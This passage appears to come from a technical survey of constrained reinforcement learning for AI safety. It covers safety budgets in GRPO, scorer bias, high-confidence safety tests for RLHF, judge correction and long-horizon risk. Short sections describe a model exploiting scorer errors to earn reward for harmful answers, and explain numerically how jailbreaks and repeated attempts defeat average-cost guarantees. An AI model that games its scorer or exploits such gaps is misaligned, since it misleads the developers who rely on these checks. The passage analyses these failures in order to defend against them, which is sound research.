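| Overall score | 0.651 | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.737 |

Separate standardisation gave the best overall score, but the model still left the drivable area in 7% of scenes, seven times the limit. In a second set of computer-generated scenes, PPO-Lagrangian scored slightly higher overall (0.536 against 0.516).

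In the third task, solving school mathematics problems, the reward favoured short answers, and the constraints required them to be correct and properly formatted. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 88.7% of the problems correctly when the algorithm standardised the scores separately, and 73.1% when it combined them before standardising them. PPO-Lagrangian reached 89.1% but needs a critic.

### When the scorer's average is wrong

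Even if λ has its full effect, it responds only to what the scorer reports. Let ε be the budget, h the true rate of harm, and b the scorer's average error, so that the scorer reports h + b. The multiplier rises while this figure is above ε and falls while it is below, so it can settle only when h + b = ε. The true rate is then

h = ε − b

Training therefore steers towards ε − b and not towards the budget. With a budget of 10%, the possible outcomes are as follows.

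| Error b | True rate at which the scorer reports 10% | Effect on λ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | settles |
| +0.03 | 7% | settles, with less harm than intended |
| −0.20 | 30% | falls to zero if the true rate is already below 30% |
| +0.16 | −6% | keeps rising until it reaches its cap |

The scorer can make any of these errors and still rank every pair of responses correctly. Han demonstrated this by raising one scorer's probabilities to the power of 0.3, which keeps their order but turns 0.1 into 0.5. Both multipliers in the experiment then rose to their cap of 10. Cubing the probabilities instead, which turns 0.1 into 0.001, switched the harm constraint off. Both effects appeared with all three random seeds.

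The main experiment trained Qwen3-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images as well as text, with budgets of 10% for helping with harmful requests and 10% for refusing harmless ones. The scorer was an open 4-billion-parameter model with no special training for the task. It ranked harmful responses well but greatly overestimated refusals, reporting an average of 18% when the true rate was 2%. This is the last case in the table. The penalty for refusing rose throughout training although the model hardly ever refused a harmless request, which made the harm budget harder to meet.

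Han corrected the scorer using about 200 labelled training responses for each question it answered. He fitted a step function to them that converts reported probabilities to actual rates without reversing the order of any two scores, which reduced the errors to about 0.01. The penalty and the budget check used the corrected scores, but the basic reward did not. The step function gives many slightly different responses the same score, so using it for the reward would have given GRPO fewer differences to compare.

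An independent language model judged the responses to 1,037 adversarial prompts that were not used in training. The figures are averages over three random seeds. Both budgeted versions standardised reward and cost separately.

| Training method | Harmful responses | Refusals on 100 harmless prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard GRPO, no budget | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Budget with the uncorrected scorer | 7.6% | 2.7% |
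| Budget with the corrected scorer | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The corrected budget did better than standard GRPO with every seed. Over-refusal was at most 2% on a larger set of 400 harmless prompts, and general ability was unchanged. Instructing the untrained model to decline harmful requests reduced harm almost as much, to 5.0%, but the model then refused 25% of the 100 harmless prompts.

The 10% budget made a difference even though standard GRPO's rate of harmful answers was already below 10% on the test prompts, because the budget applied to the training prompts. Han had selected those because the original model answered them harmfully on some attempts and safely on others. A 10% budget on such prompts doesn't mean a 10% rate among real users, so a developer who wanted that rate would need training prompts that resemble real use.

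The measured rate also depends on the judge. Han used a second judge, with access to the images, to re-score one set of runs that used GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. Correcting the scorer reduced harm from 20.8% to 12.6% according to this judge, and from 12.7% to 7.1% according to the original one. The improvement was clear with both judges, but the final rate was below 10% only with the original. In a check of 200 responses, a human annotator agreed more closely with the original judge.

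Fixed penalties worked better here than in earlier cases, provided someone knew the right value. With a different scorer, a fixed λ of 2 led to 8.1% harm, statistically indistinguishable from the 7.6% under a 10% budget with the same seed. But Han had taken the value 2 from the peak of λ in the budgeted run. When he fixed λ from the start at 1.42, its value at the end of that run, harm was 12.0%, about the same as with no penalty.

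### Agents that act over many steps

Long horizons matter again when an agent carries out a task, because an early action affects what the agent can do later. In *GPAGENTBENCH-2K*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a CMDP from 2,428 real visits to general practitioners. One language model plays the doctor and another plays the patient, who may be forgetful, impatient or distrustful. In up to ten turns, the doctor can ask questions, examine the patient and order tests. It must then either diagnose and treat the patient or refer them to a specialist. The costs include failing to refer a patient who needs it, referring one who doesn't, and spending money on tests.

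Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with standard GRPO and with Constrained GRPO, then tested it on 485 cases, of which 201 required a referral.

| | Original model | Standard GRPO | Constrained GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct diagnoses | 40.4% | 48.5% | 52.2% |
| Missed referrals | 89.6% | 83.6% | 82.1% |
| Unnecessary referrals | 21.1% | 28.5% | 26.1% |

In one case, the original and constrained models both found an irregular rectal mass in a patient. The original model diagnosed cancer and tried to treat it in general practice, while the constrained model referred the patient immediately.

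The constrained model still missed 165 of the 201 necessary referrals, compared with 168 for standard GRPO and 180 for the original model. The three-patient difference from standard GRPO is too small to show that the constraint itself reduced missed referrals. Chen and colleagues describe the result as far from clinically acceptable. They capped the safety multiplier λ at 6 to keep training stable, so λ could stop rising before the model met the safety limit.

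Larger models tested without further training made frequent referral errors. Claude Opus 4.7 made the most correct diagnoses, 70.0%, but missed 67.2% of necessary referrals. Huatuo-o1, a medical model with 72 billion parameters, missed the fewest, 39.3%, but unnecessarily referred 60.2% of the patients it could have treated.

*SafeDojo* (2026) applies a similar method to a robot arm that follows written instructions and must not touch obstacles. To avoid real collisions, the arm trains inside a *world model*, a network that predicts what the camera would show after each movement. One scorer assesses from the predicted images whether the arm is completing its task, and another estimates the probability of contact at each step. The cost of a run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2.

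In a separate simulator, the trained arm completed its task without a collision in 53.25% of runs, compared with 45.00% for the best earlier method. When the researchers moved the obstacles to positions the arm had not trained on, this advantage almost disappeared, at 49.62% against 49.50%. On a real robot, the method succeeded safely in 70% of runs across five tasks, although there were few trials.

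The predicted cost at the end of training was 0.101, about half the limit of 0.2. But in 11% of runs in the main simulator test, the arm completed its task but hit something on the way. The researchers note that meeting the limit inside the world model doesn't show that the robot meets the original constraint in use. They add that the world model's prediction errors can accumulate over a long sequence of movements, making the cost estimates less reliable.

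The starting value of λ also mattered a great deal. On one task, the rate of safe success was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, which left little time for λ to move away from a bad starting value. In such a short run, the designer still has to start close to the right penalty, although an adjustable λ is meant to make that unnecessary.

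### Does a constraint only move the problem?

All of these systems rely on someone's definition of harm, so the earlier objection applies again: constraints merely move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues responded to this objection by pointing to learned costs and easier transfer between tasks. They also argued that separating what a system should do from what it should not do gives the learning algorithm useful information about the structure of the problem, and that such information usually reduces the data it needs. They did not test the claims about transfer or easier learning experimentally.

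Safe RLHF provides evidence for learning costs separately. When crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference. Training on the overall preferences made the model more helpful but reduced harm much less than training on the separate judgments did. However, the safety labels covered only 14 categories of harm, so the cost model had little basis for penalising other kinds.

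The evidence on transfer is mixed. With the corrected scorer, Han's budget also reduced harm from 28.9% to 12.8% on HADES, a set of image-based attacks that he used for neither training nor correction. But the scorer needed correction because its estimate of how often the model refused did not carry over to the new task, although its ranking of responses did.

The critics are partly right, because a budget adds a new way to fail. A fixed penalty in GRPO needs a scorer that ranks responses correctly, and a budget also needs the scorer's average to be correct. But developers can check that average before they rely on it, since a few hundred labelled responses are enough to estimate b. They can't find the right fixed penalty from labels alone.

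The scorer's error can also change during training, because the model earns reward for any response the scorer rates as harmless, even if it is harmful. Han found that the error for harm shifted as the model learned, so he fitted the correction to responses from a whole training run. In a run that used the correction, the estimates stayed within 3 percentage points of the labelled rates from step 20 to the end of training at step 80. A much longer run would give the model more chances to exploit the scorer's errors, and developers would probably have to label new responses during training.

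A well-specified cost is not enough either. In the clinical benchmark, the program counted missed referrals by comparing the model's decisions with labels that two senior physicians had validated, so it needed no learned scorer for this harm. The constrained model still missed more than four in five of the patients who needed a referral.

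## A Seldonian safety test for a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a Seldonian safety test to Safe RLHF. Its algorithm, High-Confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), keeps Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models but returns the trained language model only if it passes the test.

A language model is easier to test than an insulin policy. The insulin algorithm had to evaluate new doses from old data, but a developer can run a language model on thousands of prompts and score the answers before any user sees them. The safety test therefore needs no importance sampling, and a few thousand prompts are enough for a tight confidence bound.

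### Pessimistic training, then one test

The developer sets some prompts aside for the safety test and trains on the rest. During training, HC-RLHF maximises the helpfulness score subject to a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K · s ≤ d, with K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

Here, s is the standard deviation of the costs, B is the number of responses in a training batch, and n is the number of safety prompts. The multiplier t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 because they balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice. As in Safe RLHF, a multiplier λ rises or falls until the model meets the constraint.

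After training, the model answers the n safety prompts and the cost model scores the answers. The algorithm returns the model if

average cost + t · s / √n ≤ d

and NSF otherwise. Suppose B = 128, n = 4,000 and s = 10. K is then about 0.5, so training aims for an average cost 5 below the limit, while the safety test requires a margin of only 0.2. With such a wide margin, a candidate should rarely fail the test, though the developer may give up some helpfulness for it.

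As a side effect, the standard deviation in the constraint penalises any response whose cost is far from the average, including very safe ones. With K = 0.5, once a response is more than two standard deviations safer than average, making it even safer lowers its training score.

### Thirty clean trials

The researchers tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. To measure the failure rate, they ran the algorithm 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and a cost limit of 0, resampling 1,000 training examples for each run. They measured each resulting model's average cost on a large separate set of prompts, and all 30 models met the limit.

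If the true failure rate were p, the probability of 30 trials without a failure would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% at p = 0.095. The trials therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 9.5%, just under the permitted 10%. This bound assumes that the trials were independent, but the resampled training sets probably overlapped.

Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the algorithm would have returned the same 30 models without it. The result is evidence for the pessimistic training, but it doesn't show that the test catches unsafe models. For that, a developer has to rely on the proof or run trials in which some candidates are unsafe.

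A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama 3.2-3B, using 72,000 training examples and 4,000 safety prompts. At limits of 0, −4 and −7, both algorithms produced a model that met the limit. At the two strictest limits, −9 and −12, only HC-RLHF did. The researchers ran only one trial per limit, which they caution is too few to establish a failure rate. They recorded only whether each model met the limit, so Safe RLHF may have missed by very little. Safe RLHF trains the model toward the limit itself, so a small error can make the model violate it. A developer could add a safety margin by hand but would have to guess its size.

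For an outside opinion, the researchers asked a GPT-4 model (GPT-4o mini, according to their appendix) to compare responses to 100 new prompts:

| Model and criterion | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2-3B, helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

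The advantage in helpfulness is unlikely to be due to chance. The advantage in harmlessness is less certain, since two equally harmless models would differ this much about 6% of the time for Llama and 10% for Qwen. This pattern is surprising for a method whose main change is a stricter safety constraint. The training algorithm might explain it, because the paper describes a version of REINFORCE, a simpler alternative to PPO, only for HC-RLHF.

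### A certificate for the cost model's opinion

The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, which may differ from the harm people would see. HC-RLHF also makes the score harder to interpret. Safe RLHF used safety labels to place the border between safe and unsafe at 0, but HC-RLHF trains its cost model only on rankings. Rankings depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit them equally well and could turn a pass into a failure.

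A limit of 0 therefore has no fixed meaning. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, trained a cost model on rankings from the same data set and found that their language model had an average cost of about 0 before any safety training. For that model, a limit of 0 would require little more than staying as safe as it was at the start. The 30 trials used the same limit but a different language model.

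A small set of human labels can also correct for a faulty scorer in the final test. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, treat the scorer as a judge that flags responses as harmful or not. They use the human labels to estimate the true positive rate (TPR), the share of harmful responses the judge flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless responses it flags by mistake. For a model exactly at the limit, the judge will on average flag a share of

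FPR + (TPR − FPR) · limit

Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge flags half of the harmful responses and 1% of the harmless ones. It will flag 5.9% of the responses from a model at the limit. A developer who accepted any model with fewer than 10% of its responses flagged could approve one whose true rate of harmful responses is 18%.

The corrected test also allows for errors in the two estimated rates. With 10,000 judge labels and 500 human labels, 50 of which mark a response as harmful, a 95% test passes the model only if the judge flags fewer than 4.5% of responses, which corresponds to a true rate of about 7%. More than 90% of the variance that determines the test's margin for error comes from the human labels, so adding judge labels would hardly help. The developer would do slightly better without a judge this weak, because a test on the 500 human labels alone would pass a model with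 a measured rate of up to 7.8%.

Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which a judge improves on human labels alone. In their experiments, which included responses from Alpaca-7B, the corrected test kept the rate of false approvals at about 5%. A rival family of methods usually approved safe models more often, but it does not show how good the judge is. The test relies on a normal approximation, which Feng and colleagues warn may be inaccurate for rare failures. It also assumes the human labels are correct, though people often disagree about what is harmful.

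Another approach is to certify the judge. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a judge's error on responses from a particular deployed model. The method needs no held-out data, because the bound depends on how far the developer can compress the changes that fine-tuning made to the judge. If a judge misclassifies at most 3% of responses, the true rate of harm is at most 3 percentage points above the reported rate. This margin is small enough to be useful when the limit on harm is 10%, but too large when the limit is one in a million.

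### Average cost and the worst responses

Like Safe RLHF, HC-RLHF limits only the average cost. Chittepu, who also led the work on HC-RLHF, and colleagues respond by constraining the whole distribution of costs. If a developer sorts each model's responses from least to most harmful, the new model's cost can be compared with the starting model's at each rank. If it is no higher at any rank, the new model is at least as safe in a much stronger sense than having no higher an average cost.

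Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), enforces this only approximately. It takes a weighted average of the improvements over all ranks, counting any rank at which the new model is worse as zero, and requires the average to be at least 10. A model could lower the cost of the safest 90% of responses by 12, raise the cost of the worst 10% by 100, and still pass with an average of 10.8. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds in full only if no rank gets worse, and say that training usually comes close to this. A developer can also give weight only to the worst responses, which turns the constraint into one on conditional value at risk (CVaR) and would make the model in this example fail.

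In tests of RAD on Qwen2.5-3B, the cost model classified 55% of the starting model's responses as safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, 92% for RAD with equal weights and 97% for RAD with CVaR weights. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o mini judged the CVaR version less harmful in 29% of comparisons and Safe RLHF less harmful in 25%. This difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. RAD also has no safety test, so it provides no stated confidence that a finished model meets its constraint.

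A simpler remedy is to keep the safety test but set the cost to 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The test would then limit the share of harmful responses, and very safe responses could not offset harmful ones. If none of 4,000 responses were harmful, the developer could conclude with 90% confidence that the true share was below 0.06%. A service that answered a million similar prompts a day could still produce up to 575 harmful responses.

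The assumption that averages follow a normal distribution causes less trouble, because it is a reasonable approximation with 4,000 prompts unless very rare responses have enormous costs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* also gives a version of the test that replaces the t-test with Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that costs have known bounds. If the developer capped costs at −30 and 30, the margin in the earlier example would grow from 0.2 to 1.0. A model trained to stay 5 below the limit would probably still pass, but the cap would hide how far any cost exceeded 30.

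### What an adversarial user breaks

The proof assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the safety test. An adversarial user breaks this assumption on purpose. The HC-RLHF paper warns that people may rephrase requests to evade detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

Suppose a model responds harmfully to 0.1% of ordinary prompts but to 50% of prompts that use a certain *jailbreak*, a wording designed to defeat safety training. If 1% of the safety prompts contain the jailbreak, the average rate of harm is 0.6%. An attacker who uses the jailbreak every time gets a harmful response half the time. If the jailbreak spreads to 10% of all prompts, the average rises to 5.1%, although the model hasn't changed.

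The attacker can exploit two of the other weaknesses as well. The cost model may be inaccurate for responses to prompts unlike any in its training data, so a test that included the jailbreak might still miss the harm. A limit on the average gives little protection against someone who can ask repeatedly and keep the worst answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1%, 100 independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 63%. The normal approximation is the only one of the four assumptions that the attacker doesn't exploit, because the developer has already used it before the attack begins.

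*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability of a harmful response to a particular prompt. Sampling gives an upper bound, but if no sample is harmful, it gives a lower bound of zero. To find a higher one, the paper's algorithm searches the tree of possible responses, following the branches that seem most likely to become harmful. Once a partial response is harmful, every continuation counts as harmful, so the algorithm can add the probability of the whole branch. The total is a valid lower bound even if the search misses other branches.

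In one test, sampling found no harmful responses and put the probability of one below 10%, while the search proved that the probability was at least about one in a million. The true value could be anywhere between. Because the search gives only a lower bound, it can prove that a model is not perfectly safe but not that the risk is small. It also relies on a harm detector, which in most of these experiments was just a list of forbidden terms.

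### Regulating an existing model

*Conformal Policy Control* describes a way to make an existing model safer without retraining it. The user needs a safe policy whose risk is already within the limit and an optimised policy that may be too risky. The method (CPC) mixes the two by limiting how much more likely any action can become:

new probability ∝ min(optimised probability, β · safe probability)

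The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The new policy is the safe policy at the smallest β and the optimised policy when β is large enough.

Suppose a medical chatbot can give a brief, detailed or speculative answer, and these are harmful with probability 1%, 3% and 30%. The safe policy chooses them with probabilities 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02, and the optimised policy with 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60.

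| β | Brief | Detailed | Speculative | Risk of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.125 (safe policy) | 80% | 18% | 2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 23% | 68% | 9% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 8.0% |
| 30 (optimised policy) | 10% | 30% | 60% | 19% |

With a limit of 5%, the best choice is β = 2. CPC can produce this policy by *rejection sampling*. It draws an answer from the optimised policy, always keeps brief and detailed answers, and keeps a speculative one one time in 15. If it rejects an answer, it draws another. This takes 2.3 draws per answer on average.

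In practice the risks in the last column are unknown, so CPC estimates them by applying importance weights to a record of the safe policy's actions and their outcomes. To be cautious, the estimate includes the next action with the worst possible outcome. CPC starts with the smallest β and raises it until the estimated risk exceeds the limit. It stops at the first β that fails, even if a larger one appears safe, because that larger β could give a risky policy that looks safe only by luck.

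The theorem bounds the expected risk of the chosen policy by

d + max(d, M − d) · ε

where M is the largest possible loss and ε measures how much β would change, in relative terms, if one record in the data were replaced. With d = 0.05, M = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%, so the limit holds exactly only if β does not depend on any single record. The proof also assumes exact importance weights, which would take too long to compute, and the experiments used approximations.

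### What the experiments controlled

The researchers tested a related method on medical answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The method removed claims whose confidence scores were too low, rather than mixing two policies. The share of remaining claims that were false stayed within the target at every level they tried, and it kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

They tested CPC itself on tasks where an algorithm chooses which data to collect or which designs to try. On three data sets, CPC kept the rate of forbidden choices within a 20% limit, and in some cases the resulting predictions were more accurate than without a limit. In another task, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates biological molecule design. Without CPC, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Moderate control slightly improved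 the final designs, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

These results show that safety limits do not always reduce performance. However, the improvement in the sequence task came at limits above 60%, which are far too loose when the potential harm is serious, and none of the experiments used CPC to control harmful answers from a chatbot.

### Expected risk or high confidence

CPC and HC-RLHF both assume that future prompts resemble past ones, so a jailbreak can defeat either guarantee. They differ in how they handle data that happens to be unrepresentative. Suppose 100 hospitals each use their own data to choose a policy that should give harmful answers at most 5% of the time.

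| Outcome across the hospitals | Average risk at most 5% | At most 10% of hospitals over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 have a risk of 2% and 50 a risk of 8% | yes, 5% | no, 50% |
| 90 have a risk of 4% and 10 a risk of 60% | no, 9.6% | yes, 10% |

A guarantee on expected risk allows the first outcome, and a Seldonian guarantee with δ = 0.1 allows the second. *Conformal Policy Control* describes high-probability bounds as protection against worst-case outcomes, but such a bound would permit the 60% risks in the second row.

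A Seldonian guarantee suits a hospital that will make one important choice, because a good result elsewhere doesn't compensate its patients for a bad one. If a laboratory runs thousands of experiments and wants to control the total losses from failures, a guarantee on expected risk is more suitable.

The choice also depends on what the user can observe. A safety test needs only a model's responses and a way to score them. CPC needs the probability of each response under both policies and a safe policy to fall back on, but it can use old data when trying a new policy would be dangerous. A chatbot developer who can test in private could use CPC to restrict a risky model, then run a safety test on the restricted model's answers to new prompts.

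## What happens to the guarantees over long horizons

The earlier guarantees are harder to meet and check when an agent makes a long series of decisions. A safety test for a chatbot can treat each response as a single decision, but a delivery robot makes hundreds in a row, and any of them can do harm. The difficulty has several separate causes, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another.

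### Small risks add up

The delivery robot's best policy has a collision risk of 0.05 on an average trip. If the trips are independent, the probability of no collision in 100 trips is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The policy meets its limit on expected collisions, but almost every robot that follows it will have a collision within 100 trips.

Suppose the owner instead wants at most a 5% chance of any collision over the whole task. The table compares the long route, which has a risk of 0.01 per trip, with this requirement.

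| Trips | Chance of at least one collision on the long route | Highest risk per trip that meets the 5% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.051% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.0051% |

For 100 trips no feasible policy exists, because even the safer route is about 20 times too dangerous. A better algorithm or more data can't change this, and a Seldonian algorithm would keep returning No Solution Found. The owner has to make the robot itself safer, for example by slowing it down, or shorten its task. Five trips on the long route, for instance, have a 4.9% chance of a collision.

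A *joint chance constraint* limits the probability that a trajectory contains any unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues describe this constraint as quite challenging to solve directly. The usual substitute, a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps, closely approximates it when the trips are independent and the limit is strict. At the highest risk allowed for 100 trips, the expected number of collisions is 0.051 and the probability of at least one is 0.050.

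But the trips may not be independent. If one robot in 100 has a faulty sensor and collides on every trip, and the others never collide, the average risk is still 0.01 per trip, yet 99% of the robots finish 100 trips without a collision. To learn the probability of harm over a long task, the owner needs records of whole tasks as well as the average per trip.

### Late harm counts for little

Many CMDP algorithms discount costs as well as rewards. With γ = 0.99, harm at step 500 counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, of the same harm now. Suppose a robot makes 300 trips without a collision, then wears out its brakes and collides on every trip from then on. Its discounted collision count is 0.99³⁰⁰ × 100 = 4.9, so it meets a limit of 5.

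*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) describes discounting as "a kind of mathematical hack" that keeps infinite sums finite. It accepts discounting for unpredictable settings such as financial markets, but warns that in robotics the discounted cost can differ dangerously from the true one. Discounting is exact if the robot has a 1% chance of breaking down for good after each trip, because the discounted number of collisions then equals the expected number before the breakdown. If the robot will certainly make 1,000 trips, the discounted number can be very different from the expected total.

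Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes harm at step 500 count for 61% of its full weight, but it also lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 1,000. The constraint violation that the CPO bound permits then grows about a hundredfold. In the strict setting of Liu, Li and Yang, the number of training episodes grows with H⁵, where H is the horizon, so a horizon ten times as long could require 100,000 times as many episodes.

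Another option is to limit the average cost per step over the long run. The robot with worn brakes averages one collision per trip, which exceeds any reasonable limit. But harm that eventually stops doesn't affect a long-run average. A robot that collides on each of its first 1,000 trips and never again has a long-run average of zero. An undiscounted total over the robot's planned working life counts every collision equally, whenever it happens, so it is usually the better choice when the owner knows how long that life will be.

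### The weights on old data explode

Importance sampling weights each trajectory by a product of probability ratios, one for each decision. The insulin experiment needed only one ratio. Suppose an old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability at each of H steps, and a new policy always chooses the first. A trajectory from the old policy has probability 1/2ᴴ of containing the first action at every step. Such a trajectory has weight 2ᴴ, and all others have weight 0. The weights average 1, as they should, but their variance is 2ᴴ − 1.

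| Steps | Variance if the new policy always chooses the first action | Variance if it does so 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 10¹⁵ | 6 |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 50 |
| 500 | 10¹⁵⁰ | 300 million |

With a million old trajectories of 50 steps, the chance that any of them matches the policy in the middle column is about one in a billion, so the estimated cost would almost certainly be zero, however harmful the policy was. Staying close to the old policy delays the problem, as the last column shows, but the growth is still exponential.

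Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid the long product by reweighting single steps instead of whole trajectories. If d(s) is the share of time that a policy spends in state s, the weight of a step is

weight = d_new(s) / d_old(s) × π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

For example, a patrol robot chooses every minute whether to spend the next minute in a hall or on a ramp. The old policy chooses each with probability 0.5, and the new one chooses the ramp with probability 0.9. The new policy therefore spends 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as much time on the ramp and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times as much in the hall. The weight for a single minute is the ratio for the robot's current location times the ratio for its next choice, so it is at most 1.8 × 1.8 = 3.24, however long the patrol lasts. The product of the choice ratios over 50 steps can reach 1.8⁵⁰ ≈ 6 × 10¹².

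The shares of time are easy to calculate in this example, but for a new policy they are usually unknown. Liu and colleagues estimate the ratio w(s) = d_new(s)/d_old(s) from a condition it must satisfy. For every state, w must equal the average, over all recorded moves into that state, of the previous state's w times the action ratio. Half of the moves into the ramp state start in the hall and half on the ramp, so the average is (0.2 × 1.8 + 1.8 × 1.8)/2 = 1.8, which equals the ramp's w. The condition is another form of the linear program's flow equation.

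In a large problem, the data rarely contain two moves into exactly the same state. The method therefore checks the condition on many weighted averages over states and chooses the w whose worst error is smallest. A neural network can search for the averages with the largest errors.

The method needs assumptions that ordinary importance sampling does not:

- The old policy has to visit every state.
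- For long-run averages, the new policy has to settle into a single long-run pattern of visits. A robot that ends up either parked in its dock or stuck at the bottom of a staircase, depending on luck, does not. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) analyses weights of this kind under a similar assumption.
- The set of weighted averages has to be rich enough to expose any error that matters.
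- The state has to contain everything relevant to what happens next.

The result is also only an estimate. The confidence bounds in the marketing experiments assume the weights are known, so a Seldonian safety test that used estimated ratios would need a further bound on the error in those ratios. The method estimates average cost per step, which does not directly give the probability that a trajectory contains any harm.

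### Rare harm needs complete runs

The owner can avoid reweighting by testing the new policy directly, if that is safe enough. But if at most one trajectory in 10,000 may be harmful, the owner needs about 30,000 independent trajectories with no harmful ones to show this with 95% confidence, or about 47,000 if one is harmful.

If a trajectory is a day's work, one robot would need 82 years for this test, and a fleet of 1,000 would need a month. The fleet's days count as independent only if conditions vary enough. A thousand robots working in the same snowstorm provide much less information than the same number working on different days.

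Each run also has to reach its end. If the tester stops every run halfway, the second half goes untested, and it may be more dangerous because the battery is low or small errors have built up. Short runs would be enough if every step carried the same independent risk, but the tester would still need about 15 million steps in total for trajectories of 500 steps.

Using old data increases the number of trajectories required, because the data must be reweighted. By a common rule of thumb, reweighting divides the effective number of trajectories by one plus the variance of the weights. For the 60% policy at 50 steps, the divisor is about 7, so the requirement rises from 30,000 trajectories to more than 200,000.

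A graded cost, such as how close the robot came to a pedestrian, gives some information in every run. Cantelli CPO uses the mean and standard deviation of such a cost, but for a rate of one in 10,000, Cantelli's inequality requires the mean to be 100 standard deviations below the limit. Under a normal distribution, 3.7 would be enough, but a normal approximation is least trustworthy for extreme events. Zhao and colleagues also use the mean and variance to limit the highest cost in a run, and with ψ = 1 their multiplier k would have to be about 100. A graded cost is still the best remedy when near misses are common and disasters are rare, but it gives no warning of a disaster that happens without earlier near misses.

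### A plan can look wrong halfway through

Engineers often let a controller recompute its plan during a task. This is harmless in an ordinary Markov decision process because an optimal plan remains optimal from every state it leads to, a property called *Bellman's principle of optimality*. Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) showed that the principle can fail when there is a limit on expected cost.

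Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's example. A system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. With probability 1/2 it enters a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever it does. Otherwise it reaches state y and chooses between two actions:

| Action at y | Reward per step afterwards | Time in bad states, judged from y | Time in bad states, judged from the start |
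| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 10 | at most 5% | at most 12.5% |
| b | 20 | 10% | 15% |

From the start, only a meets the 12.5% limit, because b would lead to 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. But a controller that replans at y with the same limit will choose b, because its 10% is within the limit from there and it earns twice as much as a. The system then averages 15% over many runs, even though the controller meets the limit each time it checks.

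Chong and colleagues show that the original plan remains optimal at y if the limit changes to account for the other branch. The unlucky half of the runs uses 10 of the 12.5 percentage points. That leaves 2.5 for the other half, so the limit at y becomes 5%. This restores consistency but makes a decision at y depend on events that can no longer happen.

The same calculation can also make the limit too loose. In a second example, a person wants to be broke at most 30% of the time. Someone who doesn't win the lottery and lives sensibly is broke 20% of the time. If the chance of winning is one in 1,000, a winner could squander everything and be broke all the time, and the average would rise only from 20% to 20.08%. A plan that is optimal at the start can break the limit badly when judged from an unlikely later state. Similarly, the policy of a delivery robot that enters a school once in 1,000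 days could meet its safety limit on average but be reckless inside the school.

Some algorithms can violate a limit on the overall average because they work backwards and apply the limit separately at each later state. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) gives an example in which a safety score must average at least 0.5. The agent is equally likely to reach state A or state B, and B always scores 0. At A, one action scores 1 but earns no reward, while the other scores 0.5 and earns a reward. The algorithm chooses the second action because it meets the limit at A, but the overall average is then only 0.25. The first action would have brought the average to 0.5.

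Other measures of risk have related problems. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Chow and Pavone, 2015) gives an example in which the first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability and the second can cost 10 in either case. The total is then 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the variance limit is below 25, the optimal policy incurs a cost of 20 in the second stage whenever the first costs 0. Every run then costs 20, so the variance falls to zero but the average cost rises from 15 to 20.

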